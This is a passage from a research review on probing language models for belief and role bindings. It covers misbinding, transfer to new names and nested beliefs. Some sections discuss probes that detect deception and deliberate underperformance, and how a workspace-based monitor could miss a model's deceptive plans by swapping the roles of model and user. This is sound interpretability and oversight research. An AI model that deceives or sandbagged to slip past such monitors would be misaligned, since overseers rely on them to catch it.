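A probe at a single token may therefore miss Anna's current belief even without any misbinding. If the text says that she believed the cup was blue and then decided it was red, the activations at the tokens before the question may encode both statements but not yet her current belief. A probe that outputs blue at the first statement has read that statement correctly, but it counts as wrong if it is scored against what she believes at the end of the story.

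Information about other objects can cause similar errors. Steele and colleagues described a cup and a bowl, each with a real and a painted colour, and trained probes on activations at a later mention of the cup. The probes read the cup's colours only 7 points better than the bowl's in Qwen2.5-3B and 9 points better in Pythia-2.8b. This advantage almost disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Yet Qwen correctly answered 85 percent of questions about two objects in two contexts, so it can find the right colour even though the activations at the word "cup" don't clearly encode it.

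Changes can also produce real misbinding. Tang and colleagues found that a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" marks the jar as gone everywhere, not just from Box 2. In the original texts each object is in only one box, so this shortcut gives the right answer. They wrote new texts to expose it and measured how often the model wrongly left out an object:

| Change in the text | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
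|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84 | 49 |
| Remove a pill from one box when another box also has a pill | 56 | 27 |
| Remove a peach and then put it in another box | 62 | 1 |

Probes could read which object had been removed from which box, both at the object's word and at the box's number. Erasing this information at the object's word brought the object back into the model's answers, but erasing it at the box's number did not. A probe at the box's number could therefore report the removal correctly, for the right box, while the model left the object out of every box. This case would belong in the last row of the table of four cases, where the probe matches the story and the model gets it wrong.

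If models handle beliefs in the same way, the sentence "Anna no longer believes the cup is blue" might also make a model less likely to answer "blue" when asked what Carla believes, even though Carla still believes the cup is blue. Researchers could test this with a story in which two people share a belief and only one gives it up.

### When the right link survives a wrong answer

*Legible Failures* measures how often a probe finds the right pairing when the model answers wrongly. Each text pairs eight entities with eight obligations, adds 64 random tokens and then asks about one entity. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the correct pairings from the activations at the end of the question, then tested it only on new texts where the model had answered wrongly.

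Across 14 models, the probe was right on about 32 percent of these failures. Guessing at random among the eight obligations would be right 12.5 percent of the time, or 14.3 percent if the probe could rule out the model's wrong answer. The probe's accuracy ranged from 8 percent in Pythia-410M to 65 percent in OPT-1.3B and was generally higher in models that did better on the task.

We can estimate how many failures contain a readable link. If the probe always succeeds when the link is readable and otherwise guesses among the eight obligations, the share λ satisfies

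0.321 = λ + (1 − λ)/8

which gives λ ≈ 0.22. In roughly four fifths of failures, then, this probe had nothing useful to read. The model may have misbound the pair, lost it, or held it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Two variants of the task resemble beliefs more closely. In one, a later instruction replaces an obligation, much as new evidence replaces a belief. In the other, an obligation applies only within a stated part of the text, much as a belief holds only for one person. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe's accuracy on the model's failures was 31 and 28 percent on these variants, close to their baselines, compared with 64 percent on the ordinary task. The encouraging results for fixed pairs may therefore not extend to beliefs that change.

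The researchers also pushed the model's activations from its own answer towards the probe's answer whenever the two differed. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points, and in Pythia-1.4B it rose from 32 to 75 percent. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors. However, the intervention also made between 3 and 36 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. Because the intervention pushes the model towards a particular word, its success shows that the probe often picked the right word, but not that the model normally uses the information the probe read.

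### Beliefs, answers and actions

Scoring a probe against the model's answers assumes that the model treats a belief in the same way whatever we ask. Steele and colleagues found a counterexample. They gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. They then trained one set of directions to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it chose:

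| Directions trained to change | Reported colour changed (%) | Chosen person changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The reported colour | 100 | 0 |
| The chosen person | 32 | 100 |

A probe could therefore match the colour the model reports and still fail to predict what the model does with the object. This separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the chosen person 49 percent of the time.

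Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, looked for the same gap in attributed beliefs. They tested four models that handle both images and text on a game in which two agents hold levers that keep gates open for a traveller. A lever holder who sees the traveller cross should let go, and one who doesn't should keep holding. The table gives the accuracy of a belief probe and the model's accuracy when asked whether the agent saw the event:

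| Model | Probe (%) | Answers, agent saw it (%) | Answers, agent did not see it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 81.5 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-4 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 78.1 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 2.0 |

The models mostly answered according to whether the event had happened, regardless of what the agent saw. But when Majumdar and colleagues asked whether the agent *knew* about the event, the same models tended to answer correctly. Scoring the probe against the model's answers would therefore give very different results for the two questions.

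The probe figures should be compared with a baseline higher than 50 percent. In some scenes the event never happens, and a model that tracks only the event is right in three of the four kinds of scene. A probe that does the same would score 75 percent if the four kinds are equally common. Probes on Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT score not far above that, while probes on Gemma-4 and InternVL2.5 score clearly higher.

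When Majumdar and colleagues pushed the activations along the belief direction, Gemma-4's accuracy changed by 33 points on the question about what the agent saw and 30 points on the question about what it knew, but by only 5 points on the question about what it should do. For Qwen2-VL, the changes were 15, 29 and 0 points. All four models nearly always advised the lever holder not to let go. This strong default could hide a smaller effect, since accuracy changes only when an answer flips, but the result is still good evidence that these models' choice of action hardly depends on the direction the probe found.

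*The belief-action gap in language model agents* examines a model's beliefs about its own situation. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model believes it is, and inferred from its past choices how much it values each position. They define the gap as

R = max over a′ of E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

where a is the action taken, V(a) is the value of the position it leads to, and E averages over the positions that the probe considers possible. R is zero if the model takes the action that looks best given its decoded belief.

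The gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the share of cases in which the probes identified the exact position also fell, from 34.8 to 13.1 percent. Better actions therefore didn't depend on the belief becoming easier to decode. The position may matter less at the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to name a direction.

Part of the fall in R may come from the estimate of what the model values. That estimate predicted 29.2 percent of new actions before reasoning, barely better than choosing among four directions at random, and 45.2 percent afterwards. If the estimate fits the later choices better, those choices will look more consistent with the model's beliefs. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway, which is more direct evidence of a gap between its beliefs and its choices.

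All three interventions pushed activations towards the probe's answer, but they required different things of the model, which may explain why their results differ. *Legible Failures* pushed the model towards the very word it should output, and this worked well. CARD changed a belief and looked for a change in a decision that should follow from it, which requires the model to carry the belief through a further step. This had almost no effect on the model's actions. In the grid world, editing activations gave only limited control over actions, while replacing the model's written reasoning redirected them much more reliably. The model may therefore base its decisions more on what it has written than on the states that probes read best.

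### Does a probe add anything to the output?

A probe that finds the right answer may add little to what a researcher could learn from the model's output. However, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found that using activations had a large advantage over using output alone. They averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then ranked new answers by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. On a set of science questions, this raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 44.4 to 66.5 percent.

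The baseline ranked each answer by the probability that the model gives its text. The method was also better at judging whether a single answer was correct, with an ROC-AUC of 0.693 compared with 0.578.

Two other studies found much smaller gains, perhaps partly because their baselines are harder to beat than a single probability score. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.002 to 0.060 over a baseline built from the model's output. On one of the two tasks, that baseline was already close to perfect, leaving little room for improvement. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over prompt features. Its explanation is that correctness depends on the world as well as on the answer, and a model doesn't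 have to represent that relation.

That explanation applies less to Anna's belief, because the story determines what she believes. *Legible Failures* used links of this kind, with mixed results. Comparing the probe's answer to the model's answer was a better way to detect errors than using the model's confidence, raising AUROC by 0.079. The gain over entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was only 0.025, and the confidence interval included zero.

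These findings are compatible because detecting an error is easier than correcting it. A researcher can use high entropy as a sign that the model is unsure about Anna, but not to tell whether she believes the cup is blue or red. A probe can sometimes identify the colour she believes it is. To show this, a researcher has to test the probe on stories that the model gets wrong, where a probe that only repeats the model's answer would also be wrong.

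## Do probes work for names and agents they were not trained on?

A probe that reads Anna's belief correctly may fail on a story about Priya and Tom. No study of belief probes seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from probes for who did what to whom, which were almost perfect on the pairs of nouns in their training data but did badly on a new pair. Probes that only distinguish what is real from what is painted or believed carry over to new objects much better, but they don't have to identify whose belief it is.

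### What a fair test has to vary

Suppose Anna and Ben always disagree, and a probe always reports the colour in the first belief that the text mentions. The probe is right about Anna's belief 90 percent of the time if her belief comes first in 90 percent of the stories, but only 50 percent of the time if it comes first in half of them.

Balancing the order is not enough if the two people sometimes agree. Let p be the share of stories in which Anna's belief comes first, and c the share in which both people believe the same colour, whatever the order. The probe's accuracy is then

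p + (1 − p)c

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, this is 75 percent for a probe that has no information about who believes what. The researcher should therefore make the two beliefs differ, or separately score the stories in which they agree.

A high average score can also hide failures when the agents appear in a particular order. If Anna comes first in 90 percent of the test stories, a probe that scores 95 percent might be right in all of those and in only half of the rest. Scoring the two orders separately would show the gap. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports this kind of gap for models' answers, and the same measure would work for probes. The probe that reads the first colour would have a gap of 100 points.

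Order is one of at least five things that a fair test has to vary:

| Factor | Change to the story | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Replace Anna and Ben with Priya and Tom | Weights that fit only the training names |
| Order | Put Ben's belief first | Reading the first colour |
| Role | Make Ben the main character, or the one who is right | Reading the main character's belief, whoever that is |
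| Object | Add a bowl about which Anna has another belief | Reading any colour linked to Anna |
| Wording | Write "is convinced" for "believes" | Detecting a particular verb |

The test should cross these five factors, so that every combination occurs. If Anna comes first in every story with "believes" and second in every story with "thinks", the order is balanced overall, but the verb and the order together still reveal which colour is hers. Two settings for each factor make 32 versions of a story, or 64 if each version also has a copy with the colours swapped.

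In training, each named agent should appear first as often as second and be right as often as wrong. Some names should appear only in the test. Success on those new names is not enough, because a probe that relies on the order of the agents also passes. The number of new names matters more than the number of stories about them. If a probe works for 80 percent of names, it has a 51 percent chance of working for all of three new ones, but only about a 1 percent chance of working for all of twenty.

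Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to interpret the resulting scores. The floor is the best score that some simple part of the input allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

U = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg defines this measure for the share of variation that a probe explains, but the arithmetic also works for accuracy. The cup story states Anna's belief, so the ceiling is 100 percent. If she comes first in 90 percent of stories, guessing from order alone is right 90 percent of the time. That is the floor, so a probe that scores 95 percent recovers half the gap between floor and ceiling. If she comes first in only half the stories, the floor is 50 percent, and the same score recovers 90 percent of the gap.

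Garg also computed floors for four influential studies that probed models for geography, Othello positions, truth and user demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up against a floor based on the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

### Who did what to whom

Dawlah and colleagues built a test that crosses several of these factors, for semantic roles instead of beliefs. Their sentences come in families of four, in which a target noun either acts or is acted on, and comes either first or second. In one family the target is "doctor". After each sentence, the researchers asked the model who treated someone and compared its scores for the two nouns:

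| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Acts | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Acts | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Acted on | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Acted on | −2.38 |

A positive number means that the model favours "doctor". The sign follows the role, and word order changes only the size.

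The main set has 2,400 sentences about three pairs: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. It uses four grammatical constructions, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the passive voice. Linear probes at the end of the sentence were 97.5 to 98.9 percent accurate on pairs that also occurred in training.

To test new nouns, the researchers trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third. At the end of the sentence, accuracy fell to 28.3 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. At the target noun itself, it was modestly above chance. The table gives the results at that noun, in percent:

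| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 59.4 | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| Word directions only | 52.4 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Everything except the word directions | 62.6 | 60.3 | 60.5 |
| The same number of random directions | 71.3 | 61.3 | 57.5 |

### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Reversing all the probe's answers would raise its score from 28.3 to 71.7 percent. The probe therefore picks up something related to the role, but with the wrong sign for the new pair.

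Dawlah and colleagues attribute this inversion to the probing set-up because it affected every kind of input, including the full activations, which give near-perfect results within pairs. So they treat accuracy within pairs as their main result. They don't identify which part of the set-up caused the inversion.

The label may well be the cause. It records the role of the target noun, but at the end of "The doctor treated the nurse", the probe has no input indicating which noun is the target. If the target is always the doctor in training, the probe can learn that, but it then has no basis for choosing between new nouns such as a driver and a passenger.

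That would explain a score near 50 percent, and a little geometry shows how it could go lower. Suppose that these directions separate the two roles in the three pairs:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction works perfectly for its own pair. A probe trained on the first two pairs might use the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), which points exactly opposite to d₃. It would then misclassify every sentence about the third pair. The same happens whichever pair the researcher leaves out. Real activations won't be this neat, but a probe can score below chance even if the model hasn't confused the roles.

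When a probe reads activations at the target noun, it is clear which noun the label concerns, but the activations often can't reveal the noun's role yet. Two of the four sentences about the doctor and the lawyer begin with "The doctor", and the model can't attend to later words, so the activations at "doctor" are identical in both. No probe at that position can beat chance on those two sentences, which limits its accuracy on all four to 75 percent. If the other constructions work the same way, scores of 59.4 to 64.4 percent are 38 to 58 percent of the way from chance to that limit.

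So different nouns may well share part of the role code. But in Qwen, a probe on 16 random directions transferred better than one on the full activations, which suggests that the full probe relied heavily on features of its training pairs. Random directions are an unreliable comparison, though. In a steering experiment, Steele and colleagues found that three random directions at the same layer changed the model's answer in 2 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the direction. The transfer figures are also rough, because they come from only three pairs of nouns.

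### The verbalizable workspace

The word directions come from Gurnee and colleagues, who in 2026 described a "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the activations that researchers can translate into words. A monitor could search this workspace for deceptive plans before the model writes anything.

The translation gives each word w in the vocabulary a direction

v_w = Jᵀu_w

where J describes how, on average, a small change in the activations at one layer changes those at the last layer, and u_w is the vector that turns the last layer's activations into a score for w. Adding v_w to the activations therefore tends to make the model more likely to produce that word.

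Dawlah and colleagues read the workspace at a token by picking the word direction that best matched the activations, then the one that best matched what was left, and so on, up to 16 directions. They refitted the directions' weights at each step and allowed no negative weights. The workspace accounts for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in activations, according to Gurnee and colleagues, but swapping concepts within it strongly affects the model's output.

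Even within familiar pairs, the probe could barely read role from these word directions. Tuning its penalty on large weights raised its accuracy to at most 64.5 percent, compared with 67.8 to 72.4 percent for random directions. On a new pair, accuracy with the word directions was almost exactly at chance, as the table shows.

### Steering and removing the workspace

The workspace might still affect how the model assigns roles, so Dawlah and colleagues looked for the direction that most raises the target noun's score over the other noun's. On Gemma-3-12B, pushing the activations along this direction raised the log-odds by 0.94, and pushing them the opposite way lowered the log-odds by 0.99. A push of the same size in a random direction lowered them by 0.01.

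A push can change the answer without changing who the model thinks did what. In the family about the doctor and the lawyer, the average log-odds are 8.56 when the doctor acts and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. If a push adds 1 to both, the model says "doctor" more readily but separates the two situations just as well. A change in the roles themselves should shrink the gap. The researchers measured this with

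B = −½ (ΔG₊ + ΔG₋)

where ΔG₊ and ΔG₋ are the changes in the gap when they push towards acting and towards being acted on. B is positive if the gap shrinks on average.

On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave B = −0.181, while a control push along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence, such as "chef", gave −0.216. The other two models showed no effect beyond the controls either. The directions therefore changed what the model reported about roles, but there was no sign that they changed the roles it had assigned.

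This null result is hard to interpret because a check on the method failed. Dawlah and colleagues replaced one noun's word direction with another's, such as "doctor" with "nurse", which should have raised the probability of the new noun by at least 0.05. It rose by 0.0048 at most. The edits may have missed the relevant directions or been too weak. They propose calibrating future edits against activations copied from a sentence with the opposite roles.

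They also removed the ten most active word directions at one token and tested whether the model could still answer. To separate roles from general damage, they used a second question, about which person fits a professional description. The deficit is the fractional drop in the model's margin on the role question minus the fractional drop on the second question. These are the results of removal at the target noun:

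| Model | Correct about roles before (%) | After (%) | Deficit | Deficit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 76.8 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3 | 73.6 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0 | 74.0 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the word directions clearly impaired the model's ability to identify roles, while its accuracy on the second question stayed at 92 percent. The effect appeared with three versions of the word directions, but only at the noun, not at the end of the sentence. The word directions can therefore affect how the model computes a role without containing the result.

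Dawlah and colleagues count this as the only positive result. They exclude Gemma-3-12B because the two questions were not equally easy for it before the removal, and its accuracy fell on both. Excluding it is reasonable, but the drop is large enough that Gemma-3-12B may be affected too. Gemma-3-27B-IT is also the only instruction-tuned model of the three, so the study doesn't show whether size or tuning explains the difference.

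### What a monitor could miss

A monitor that only lists active words would give much the same output whether a model was planning to deceive its user or the user was planning to deceive the model, although only the first model is dangerous. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that such a monitor would reveal what the model is about to report, but could miss a role assignment that the model represents.

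Probing the full activations would help only if the probe worked for the people or systems it has to monitor. A probe trained on sentences about doctors and nurses might swap the roles when applied at the end of a sentence about the model and the user, as it did for new pairs of nouns. That would be worse than guessing, because the probe would flag the user's plans and miss the model's. Including "model" and "user" in the training sentences is an obvious precaution, but in a conversation the model's plans may never appear as a sentence.

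These experiments test probes for semantic roles, not beliefs. Each sentence describes one event, nobody in it holds a false belief, and the probe only has to choose between two roles. A belief probe has to find which of several colours Anna believes an object to be, even when the text also gives the true colour. The results suggest that a belief probe may be less accurate on new nouns, but they don't show by how much.

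### A probe that works on a new object

Steele and colleagues report a much better result for distinguishing a painting from reality. In their texts about a cup and a bowl, they found the direction that separates the two contexts in the activations at "cup". The same direction classified the context correctly at "bowl" 88 to 100 percent of the time, about as well as at "cup".

The direction also works for properties other than colour. In texts about hair, wealth, height, material and size, a direction that separated reality from a film transferred between properties with 83 percent accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B and 89 percent in Pythia-2.8b. It transferred almost perfectly between people and objects.

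The researchers' account of the activations explains why this works. They found that the object and the context contribute almost independently, so that

h(object, context) ≈ m + e(object) + s(context)

where m is an average, e depends only on the object and s only on the context. This sum explains 92 to 95 percent of the variation between the average activations for each combination. The difference between the painting and reality is then the same for every object:

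h(cup, painting) − h(cup, reality) ≈ h(bowl, painting) − h(bowl, reality)

A linear probe that learns this difference from cups should work for bowls.

The result is limited because the same formula has no term that links the object to its colour. Adding terms for names and colours would not show which name goes with which colour, so a probe can transfer very well by reading the context alone. When Steele and colleagues tried to read the colours at the word "cup", they could read the bowl's colour almost as easily as the cup's. The question "painting or reality?" also has the same two answers in every text, unlike "Anna's or Ben's?", whose answers change with the characters.

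Probes were less accurate when the wording varied. Probes for the colour in nine types of context, such as beliefs, dreams and films, scored 69 to 84 percent at their best layers with four phrasings per type, compared with 89 to 95 percent with fixed phrasing. Chance was 25 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the router that selects belief over reality did transfer from "believes" to "reckons" and "is convinced".

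### From one character to the next

When a text lists several characters, a probe trained to read the current character's trait may not work for the previous character's. Bogdan and Lindsey found a correlation of only 0.11 between the weights for reading the two. A probe trained on the current character would therefore be nearly useless for the previous one, even if both names appeared in its training data.

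Their own readout gets round this with four linear classifiers and a small router for each place in the list, which chooses how much weight to give each classifier:

p = softmax(Σₖ αₖWₖᵀh)

Here h stands for the activations, Wₖ for the weights of classifier k, and αₖ for the weight the router gives that classifier. The readout identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's well. It was less accurate for characters further back, except for the first in the list. The router depends on a character's position in the list, not the name, so the readout should work for new names as long as their positions are known.

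The same arrangement appeared when the user and the model described themselves instead of inventing characters. A probe trained on characters might therefore also work for the user, but the experiment was about traits such as patience and bravery, not beliefs.

Wording can make it harder for a model to link names to actions. Bogdan and Lindsey tried sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", in which "food" completes both statements. Several large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled to answer who did what, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. A probe tested on such sentences may therefore fail because the model did not link the names and actions correctly.

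### Why probes fail outside their training data

Probes for other properties can work on words they were not trained on. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on everyday examples, then tested it on a dataset that uses nonsense words. The probe scored near chance up to layer 16, but at layer 24 it scored 0.844 for direct links and 0.913 for indirect ones. Probes trained on the nonsense words themselves scored 0.981 and 0.988. A test at only one layer could easily have missed the transfer.

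Probes for deception have transferred less consistently. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations during role-play and tested it on three other datasets. The probe's ROC-AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on a dataset about deliberately performing badly. Probes trained on these three datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception.

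To find out what went wrong, Yoo and Skapars identified the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. For each new dataset, they searched these for the few directions that worked best for a probe trained only on role-play. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe performed almost as well as one trained on the new data. The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, so it shows that a transferable probe exists but not how to find one without those labels.

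The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. They seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenes. Transfer improved when another language model picked directions whose descriptions referred to deception in general terms. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The descriptions were based on examples that activate each direction, and the researchers didn't check them by intervening on the model.

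A probe can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trace this to superposition, in which a model packs more concepts into its activations than there are dimensions. Suppose three concepts A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a probe has to detect A. Its training data contain only the first two of these combinations:

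| Concepts present | Activations | Contains A? | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1) | Yes | 2 |
| B and C | (0, 0) | No | 0 |
| A and C | (1, −1) | Yes | 0 |

The line halfway between the two training points classifies a text as containing A if the sum is above 1. This rule classifies both training texts correctly but gets the text with A and C wrong. A probe that used only the first number would get all three right, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it.

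With more concepts, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Recovering the active concepts takes roughly 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical model has around 4,000. The nonlinear method, which solves for the active concepts separately in each text, handled new combinations almost perfectly when it had the true concept directions. The main difficulty was learning those directions from the activations, and sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for this, often got them wrong.

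If "Anna", "Ben", "blue" and "red" share dimensions in this way, a probe trained on Anna with blue and Ben with red could fail on Anna with red, even though both names and both colours appeared in its training data. This is a reason to test probes on new combinations as well as new names.

A probe's accuracy can drop on new data because the data reveal less about the right answer, even if the probe and the model are not at fault. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the total weight of the evidence. On a new kind of data, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the most it could have explained also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78 percent of the gap before the change and 82 percent after it. This explanation doesn't apply to Priya and Tom, since a text that states their beliefs determines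 the right answer just as fully as one about Anna and Ben.

### The missing test for belief probes

Zhu and colleagues tested their belief probes on held-out data, but the probes only had to distinguish one protagonist from an all-knowing observer. The later experiments on belief and reality also used separate training and test texts, but both came from a few templates and short lists of names and colours. Propositional probes trained on templates also worked on stories and partly on Spanish text, but the names came from the same fixed list. Belief probes also lose accuracy when an irrelevant sentence follows the story, so a test with new names should at first change only the names.

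A probe could pass a test with any number of new names and still be unable to distinguish one mistaken person from another, because the signal it reads may not depend on who holds the belief. Sahin and colleagues, for example, found directions that worked for photographs, which have no believer, as well as for beliefs.

A direct test needs stories with two people who are both wrong in different ways, and names that never occur in training. If Anna's place in the training stories always goes to the person mentioned first, the possible readings make different predictions:

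| What the probe reads | New names, same order as in training | New names, balanced order |
|---|---|---|
| The first belief | 100% | 50% |
| Features of the training names | About 50% | About 50% |
| The match between a name and a colour | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the model binds every belief correctly and that the probe always outputs one of the two believed colours. A researcher could test a bilinear readout on the new name without retraining it, because it takes the activations at that name as an input. A linear probe with separate weights for Anna and Ben has no output for Priya, so the researcher would first have to choose which set of weights to use for her.

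## Do probes work for beliefs about beliefs?

No study seems to have trained a probe on first-order beliefs, such as "Anna thinks the cup is blue", and tested it on second-order ones, such as "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue". Interventions on activations suggest that a probe for the colour would still work on second-order beliefs, while a probe for who holds the belief might not. Models can answer many questions about nested beliefs without tracking every level of belief, so high scores on these questions are limited evidence that they track all the levels.

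### The order of the names

Swapping the names in "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue" gives a different belief, and either person may be wrong about the other. As *Mind the Perspective* (2026) points out, a model therefore has to represent Ben's belief within Anna's perspective. It can't simply use what Ben actually believes.

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, wrote a program that keeps a separate graph for each ordered chain of characters. The graph B_Anna,Ben stores what Anna thinks Ben believes, and is separate from B_Ben,Anna. They treat what Anna thinks she believes as Anna's own belief, so n people have n(n − 1)^(k − 1) chains of length k. Ten people have 10 first-order beliefs about the cup, 90 second-order ones and 810 third-order ones.

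We can extend the original cup story so that every belief has its own colour. The cup is still green.

| Belief | Colour |
|---|---|
| Anna's belief | Blue |
| Ben's belief | Red |
| What Anna thinks Ben believes | Yellow |
| What Ben thinks Anna believes | White |

A probe for what Anna thinks Ben believes should output yellow. If it outputs red, it has read what Ben himself believes, and if it outputs white, it has read what Ben thinks Anna believes.

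Suppose the activations y at each colour word contain references to both people. A bilinear readout could run the same match test on each name and add the results:

s = x_AnnaᵀMy + x_BenᵀMy

This sum doesn't depend on whose name comes first, so the readout would report the same colour for both nested beliefs. It needs one test for the outer holder and another for the inner one:

s = x_outerᵀM₁y + x_innerᵀM₂y

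Even this works only if the model marks the two roles differently.

### How well models answer second-order questions

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* tests models on a simpler text, in which Ben is wrong about the cup's colour and Anna knows the truth. The model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The two sentences come in random order, and guessing between the two colours would score 0.50. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports these results for Qwen2.5-7B:

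| Version and prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 0.09 |
| Base model, a few examples | 0.11 |
| Base model, prompt that sets out the reasoning steps | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no examples | 0.94 |

Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, usually by giving the true colour, unless the prompt led them through the nested reasoning. The researchers call such a prompt a scaffold. A shorter scaffold, with only two steps (Ben's belief, then Anna's view of it) and no rule for choosing the answer, still raised the 7B and 14B base models to scores of 0.99 and 1.00. The poor scores without a scaffold therefore don't show that base models lack the information, and a probe's accuracy on second-order beliefs may depend heavily on the prompt.

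The type of story matters too. In a second version, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another moves it. The question is where the second character thinks the first believes the object is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.97 on this version, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.88 on the first version to close to chance because it mostly answered by position. A probe that worked for Llama on the first type of story could fail on the second because the model no longer tracks the belief.

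In both versions, the right answer is also what the inner character believes, so a model that ignores "Anna thinks" and completes "Ben thinks the cup is" will be correct. The text about the cup doesn't say that Anna knows what Ben thinks. A score of 0.94 shows that the model can avoid giving the true colour, but not that it represents Anna's view of Ben.

### The same slot, a different router

The researchers also looked for the value slot, a small subspace that holds a first-order belief's colour, and the router, a small subspace that selects that colour for the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the slot for first-order beliefs had 90 percent as much control over second-order answers as over first-order answers. The slot for second-order beliefs had 100 percent as much control over first-order answers as over second-order answers. They conclude that a nested belief uses the same slot as a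 first-order belief. This is unsurprising if the slot simply encodes which colour word is at a token.

First-order and second-order beliefs had different routers. The researchers tested this with a text about deception in which the nested belief has its own colour, so the model couldn't succeed by reporting the first-order belief. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, neither router affected answers about the other order of belief. The copied activations also never brought over the colour from their original text, so they seem to have selected a belief without supplying its content.

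Each result comes from a single model, and the two models differ. The slot test gave the smaller, instruction-tuned model chat prompts, while the router test gave the larger base model a few completed examples. No one has yet shown both parts of the arrangement in the same model.

### Composed contexts

The companion paper gives broader support, though mostly for contexts other than beliefs about beliefs. Steele and colleagues tested combinations such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", which places a belief in the past. For each combination, they compared the slot and router with those of a simpler context, in this case Alice's present belief. The table gives transfer as a share of the effect on the subspace's own context:

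| Combination | Slot transfer | Highest router transfer | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past belief | 0.90 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Photograph of a painting | 0.885 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Painting within a belief | 0.968 | 0.019 | 3 |

Random subspaces transferred at most 0.03 in the slot tests. For past beliefs, the slot figure comes from one model, but the router result held in two model families. Steele and colleagues conclude that a new combination reuses the slot but gets its own router.

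Models didn't separate every combination. When a text said that someone might believe one thing and does believe another, models asked for the possible belief gave it only 4 to 62 percent of the time and often gave the actual belief instead. A probe for possible beliefs would therefore read activations from a model that often doesn't distinguish them from actual beliefs.

The photograph and the painting occur in both orders, which makes them the closest parallel to exchanging Anna and Ben. But Steele and colleagues compared each combination's router only with the router for its simpler context. They don't report whether the router for a painting of a photograph also works for a photograph of a painting, so we don't know whether routers encode the order of nesting.

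It is also unclear whether a new router has separate parts, such as one for "past" and one for "belief" in the router for a past belief. The training method can't show this, because it searches for whatever distinguishes a combination from its simpler context. If the code for "Anna thinks Ben thinks" has one part for the outer holder and one for the inner holder, a probe could learn the parts and read pairs it wasn't trained on. If each pair has an unrelated code, a probe covering ten people would need training examples for all 90 pairs.

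### What this predicts for probes

These interventions suggest what would happen to a probe trained only on first-order beliefs, but the following predictions are inferences that nobody has tested:

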